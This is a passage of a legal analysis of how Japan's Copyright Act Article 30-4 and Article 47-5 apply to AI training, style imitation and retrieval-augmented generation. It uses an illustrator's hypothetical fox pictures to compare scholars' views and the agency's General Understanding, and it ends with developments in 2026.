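| Requires lawful access to the work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Allows acts other than copying | No | No | No | Only to verify results or for joint research | Yes |
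| Overrides contracts that forbid analysis | Yes | For scientific research only | No | Yes | No |

Singapore's law is the closest to Japan's. A company in either country can analyse works for profit, and copyright owners cannot opt out. But in Singapore the company must have lawful access to the works, and it can share its copies only for limited purposes. Article 30-4 has neither restriction, although the proviso still applies.

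Ueno warns that rigorous comparison is not always straightforward, and the last row of the table shows one reason. Japanese law does not override contracts that forbid analysis, and it allows owners to block analysis by technical means. A publisher in Japan can put its articles behind a login and make subscribers promise not to analyse them. A subscriber who breaks the promise may be safe under copyright law but could still be sued for breach of contract. In Singapore, a subscriber could disregard the promise if the analysis met the conditions of the exception.

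## When is training an AI model a non-enjoyment use?

Suppose an illustrator has posted 3,000 pictures online, many of them of a fox in a yellow raincoat. A developer copies them, along with billions of other images, to train a general image model. A merchandise company further trains a finished model on 40 of the fox pictures so that its customers can order the fox in any pose. A stock-image company further trains a finished model on all 3,000 pictures, but only to make new pictures in her style. None asks her permission. Under the main view in the General Understanding, Article 30-4 covers the developer and normally the stock-image company, but not the merchandise company. Scholars disagree about the two companies that further trained a model on her pictures alone.

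### General training

To train an image model, a developer copies pictures onto its servers, converts them into numbers and runs a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the values that determine its output. As Echi explained in 2020, the program extracts and compares features of many works, so training counts as data analysis.

The drafters had AI training in mind. In January 2018 the Agency for Cultural Affairs explained the bill to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets legislation. The agency wrote that machine learning copies works but doesn't normally display them to anyone, and that there is no enjoyment without human perception.

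The model may later generate a picture very like one of hers. Ueno treats that as a separate question because generating a picture is a different act from copying pictures to train a model. Output infringes copyright if it is similar to a protected work and depends on it. Similarity means people can directly perceive the essential features of the original expression in the output, so a shared style is not enough. Dependence means the output was based on the work, so someone who happens to draw the same fox without knowing hers has not infringed.

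Dependence is harder to apply to AI. A person who once saw the fox but has completely forgotten it may not depend on it. But the General Understanding would generally presume dependence if a model's training data included her pictures, even if the user had never heard of her. The user might rebut the presumption by showing that technical safeguards prevent the model from generating the original expression in its training data. Ueno thinks the question of when this would succeed needs more study.

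Users therefore risk infringing by accident. In Echi's view, however, a user who couldn't know what was in the training data would not owe damages merely for generating the picture, though the illustrator could still ask a court to stop further copying. A user who publishes the picture should first check for similar works, and may owe damages if they don't.

Ueno separates training from output, so he can defend free training without defending infringing output. In his 2024 slides, he hopes for technology that blocks such output while leaving training free. The separation is harder to maintain when a company trains a model to produce a particular output.

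### Training meant to reproduce her pictures

The merchandise company also extracts and compares features of images. But the subcommittee reasoned that one act can have several purposes, and that Article 30-4 does not apply if one of them is enjoyment. Its main example is further training of an existing model that is intended to make it output all or part of the original expression in the training data. This rule covers collecting and preparing the pictures as well as the training.

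The company cannot avoid the rule just by denying that intention. The subcommittee added that training on a small amount of data may also have a coexisting enjoyment purpose if the developer wants output strongly influenced by the works' expression. Matsushita reads these passages as a single test of whether, on the facts, the aim is to produce output in which people can directly perceive the original expression.

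Ueno supports the subcommittee's position with an argument from Article 47-5, the rule on showing small portions of works with search or analysis results. Its second paragraph also permits the copying needed to prepare for this. For example, a plagiarism checker may store many books and articles and display the passages that match a student's essay. Ueno finds it understandable that only Article 47-5 should apply when a developer plans such output, since parliament set separate conditions for analysis that ends in showing people parts of the works. Maeda argues more strongly that the permission in Article 47-5 would be unnecessary if Article 30-4 already covered that copying.

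Matsushita replies that the articles can overlap, because Article 47-5 permits preparatory copying only for the purpose of displaying results. Another weakness in Maeda's argument is that Article 47-5 also covers search services, so its rule on preparation would still be needed for search even if Article 30-4 covered analysis. The argument shows that parliament thought about analysis with visible output, but not that it meant to exclude all such analysis from Article 30-4.

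Article 47-5 is unlikely to help the merchandise company. It allows only minor uses incidental to providing search or analysis results, and here the picture of the fox is the product.

### "Frequently" or "remarkably frequently"?

A developer may not admit to wanting to reproduce an artist's pictures, and a model may sometimes reproduce them even when its developer didn't intend it. The subcommittee concluded that when a model generates a picture with the artist's original expression, this does not ordinarily show, by itself, that the developer had an enjoyment purpose during training. However, if the model generates such pictures "remarkably frequently", that may be one factor in inferring such a purpose.

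The draft of 20 December 2023 said only "frequently". In comments dated 2 January 2024, Ueno objected that businesses might feel they had to prevent frequent overlaps or lose the benefit of Article 30-4. The subcommittee then added "remarkably".

The change matters most to general developers. A model can memorise a picture that appears many times in its training data, even if the developer considers this a defect. Under the earlier wording, the frequent appearance of one popular character might have cast doubt on whether the original training was lawful. The final wording makes it harder to treat a failure to prevent copies as evidence that the developer wanted to make them.

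Neither version sets a threshold for frequency, which depends partly on what users ask for. If thousands of people request the fox by name, the model may produce it often, but that would be weak evidence of why the developer copied the pictures. The evidence would be stronger if customers asked for "an animal in the rain" and kept getting her fox.

### Is data analysis always non-enjoyment use?

Echi and the former judge Makiko Takabe think that copying for data analysis is always non-enjoyment use and cannot have a coexisting enjoyment purpose, whatever the developer hopes to generate. In a 2024 book chapter summarised by Matsushita, Echi argues that because Article 30-4 lists data analysis as an example of non-enjoyment use, meeting the definition of data analysis should be enough. The list would be pointless if defendants also had to prove that they had no enjoyment purpose. Echi also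 argues that parliament assumed nobody enjoys a work when someone feeds it into an AI system, since generating content is a separate process.

Matsushita, a lawyer at the firm Nishimura & Asahi, goes further. His article reaches four conclusions:

1. Machine learning involves no human perception of the works, so there is no enjoyment purpose to discuss.
2. Even training meant to output the works' expression has no enjoyment purpose in law, provided it meets the definition of data analysis.
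3. The proviso protects only income from markets for non-enjoyment uses, so a creator's losses from style imitation do not directly count.
4. The real problem is similar output, so owners should pursue developers for their part in that output, and they lose nothing if the law permits training broadly.

Ueno worries that the subcommittee's rule could reach ordinary products. For example, a company might adjust a translation model's training data to get more polished prose, and one could say that the company wants the model to output the expression in that data. He believes the 2009 exception permitted this training. He also objects that developers could not judge whether training was lawful without knowing how people would later use the model, which is a serious problem because infringement can be a crime.

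The main difficulty for his view comes from an example given by one of the officials who drafted the provision. A service scans its customers' books fully automatically. Nobody perceives the text during scanning, but the copying is still for enjoyment because the customers will read the files. Matsushita answers that training produces a set of parameters, which nobody can view as a picture or read as a story, and that someone must take a further step to generate anything.

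That answer works for a developer that releases a general model. It is less convincing for the merchandise company, which trains the model and sells the pictures itself. Matsushita accepts that the two steps could be assessed together when one company takes both, but he would keep them apart so that developers can predict the result. Predictability is a good reason for a clear rule, but the test in Article 30-4 is the purpose of the use, and the company copies pictures to train the model because it plans to sell pictures of the fox.

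Echi's point about the list is stronger. Supporters of the subcommittee's rule answer it with the agency's example of a public film screening presented as a technical test, which shows that giving a use a label from the list does not determine its purpose. But the drafting history also includes a 2018 example of an audio equipment trial in which volunteers choose the prototype that makes music most pleasant to hear. The agency would have allowed the trial despite the volunteers' enjoyment because the main purpose was testing. That is hard to reconcile with a rule under which any enjoyment purpose, however minor, removes the permission.

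Matsushita's claim that owners lose nothing depends on whether courts would hold developers responsible for output. Japanese courts can treat a company as the one making a copy even when a customer presses the button, as the Supreme Court did in a 2011 case about a television recording service. Echi would normally apply this reasoning to a model's developer, because the developer chose the training works. Takabe expects it to apply only in limited cases and would more readily treat the developer as having helped the user infringe.

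The difference matters because, as Matsushita acknowledges, a court can order someone to stop only if that person is the infringer or likely to become one. On Takabe's view, the illustrator might get damages from a developer whose users generate the fox but be unable to stop the developer from supplying the model. She would also have to wait for infringing pictures to appear. So copyright owners lose something if they can't act at the training stage.

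### Systems that retrieve documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an AI system answers questions by searching a collection of documents and passing the relevant passages to a language model, which writes the answer. The operator copies the documents so that the system can retrieve passages from them, which makes it easier to argue that the operator wants to show users their contents.

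The agency's May 2024 English overview of the General Understanding lists collecting works as input for RAG among its examples of copying that fails the non-enjoyment requirement, according to a summary, *Japan Copyright Office on AI and Copyright* (2024). The passage of the General Understanding that Ueno quotes is less categorical. It says that Article 47-5 may cover the use of works in generating answers even where Article 30-4 does not apply. This leaves open the possibility that Article 30-4 covers some systems, perhaps those that take only facts from the documents and reproduce none of their wording.

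Ueno compares RAG with services that people had already discussed under Article 47-5. One such service analyses past cases to recommend a medical treatment, and shows doctors parts of the material behind its recommendation. Similarly, a system asked which illustrators draw foxes might list their names and show a thumbnail of work by each. A full-size picture would probably not count as minor use, and an answer that reproduced most of a news article certainly would not. Ueno expects the scope of Article 47-5 to become a major issue as companies develop more of these services.

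### Training meant to imitate her style

The stock-image company sells thousands of pictures in the illustrator's style, none of which reproduces her original expression. She loses commissions but has no claim over the output. On the usual reading, the company also has no enjoyment purpose, because only enjoyment of a work's original expression counts. Koji Okumura, who edited a book on AI and copyright with Ueno, holds that this depends on what carries over from the training works into the output. If only their style carries over, nobody enjoys those works through the model.

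The two may be hard to separate in practice. Whatever the company calls the service, it is probably reproducing her expression if every new picture contains a fox with the same face and raincoat.

If it avoids this, her remaining argument is the proviso. The subcommittee's main view was that imitations sharing only style or other ideas with her work do not unreasonably prejudice her interests as copyright owner, even if a flood of them replaces demand for that work. But it also recorded "a certain number" of opinions that the interests in the proviso need not be the same as the losses that infringement causes, so lost demand could count.

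The wording drew intense debate. Ueno says this is the only place where the General Understanding puts a minority opinion of this kind in the main text rather than in a footnote.

Echi explained in 2020 why somemight want to intervene at the training stage. Once a film made by AI is on the market, it may be too late to prevent the damage, and if the film copies only a style, the owner can object just to the copying done for training. In 2024 he argued that the proviso applies when a developer targets one owner's works, copies all or many of them, and uses them to generate competing content in the same style.

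Ueno makes three objections to the minority view. The most basic is that losing customers to a similar style does not harm an interest that copyright protects, so it can hardly be unreasonable prejudice to "the interests of the copyright owner". This follows if the proviso must respect the limits of copyright, as his inherent-limitation approach requires. Echi could reply that the company also copied 3,000 protected pictures, whereas an artist could have learned the style just by looking at them. But if the same copying is lawful when the output does not compete with her, her objection is to the competing style, which copyright does not protect.

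Ueno also compares style training with reverse engineering. If a company studies a program and then writes a rival one using the same unprotected algorithms, the first program's owner may lose sales, but Ueno doubts that the proviso should apply. On this view, lost sales alone cannot be the test. The comparison does not settle how courts should treat a model that produces thousands of competing works, but anyone who would treat it differently has to explain why scale changes the nature of the interest.

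His remaining objection is that the minority view could discourage companies from developing specialised models that generate content on a large scale. Someone who cares more about illustrators' livelihoods than about innovation could accept that outcome.

Echi's position shows how the dispute can move from one part of Article 30-4 to another. He reads the main rule broadly, so that all data analysis passes it, but he also reads the proviso broadly. Most scholars do the reverse, according to Matsushita: they exclude training meant to reproduce works under the main rule, and confine the proviso to markets for non-enjoyment uses. The illustrator's case would probably come out as follows:

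| | General training | Training to reproduce the fox | Training to imitate her style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main view in the General Understanding | Permitted | Not permitted, because of its purpose | Permitted |
| Echi | Permitted | Probably not permitted, because of the proviso | Not permitted if it targets her works and competes with them |
| Matsushita | Permitted | Permitted, but the company may be liable for output | Permitted |

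### The position in late 2026

Ueno's 2026 English article is a translation of one he published in Japanese in 2024, with the same arguments. He describes the General Understanding as provisional and expects the discussion to continue as technology and foreign law develop.

In August 2026 the government adopted a code to make training more transparent. It covers generative AI providers, including foreign companies that serve the Japanese market. The code is not legally binding, but providers that don't comply should explain why (Amber V, 2026, *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data*). It asks them to describe their training data and how they collected it. Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*, published when the code was still a draft, gave the example of a copyright owner who finds a similar AI-generated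 work online and begins preparing a lawsuit. The owner could ask whether the training data included the original, although providers would not have to reveal trade secrets.

An answer would help the illustrator prove dependence, but she may not get one. *Five Companies File on First Day of Generative AI Intellectual Property Code* (Kanehiro Akinai, 2026) reports that the government began accepting filings on 26 October and that five companies filed that day. Two of them, Google and the Japanese company ABEJA, said they would not answer owners' queries about individual web addresses. The office that receives the filings does not review them.

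No Japanese court appears to have decided how Article 30-4 applies to AI training. The Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi newspapers sued the AI search company Perplexity in Tokyo in August 2025, but no judgments in those cases appear to have been reported. Because Perplexity retrieves articles to answer questions, a ruling might concern RAG and Article 47-5 more than training.

A Tokyo court ruled on AI imitation on 30 September 2026, but under the right of publicity rather than copyright. This right protects the commercial value of a famous person's identity. The voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda had asked TikTok's operator to remove more than 180 videos that he said imitated his voice. According to TBS NEWS DIG's *Ruling Recognises Voice as Protected by the Right of Publicity*, the court dismissed his claim because the videos were already gone, but held for the first time that the right can cover a voice.
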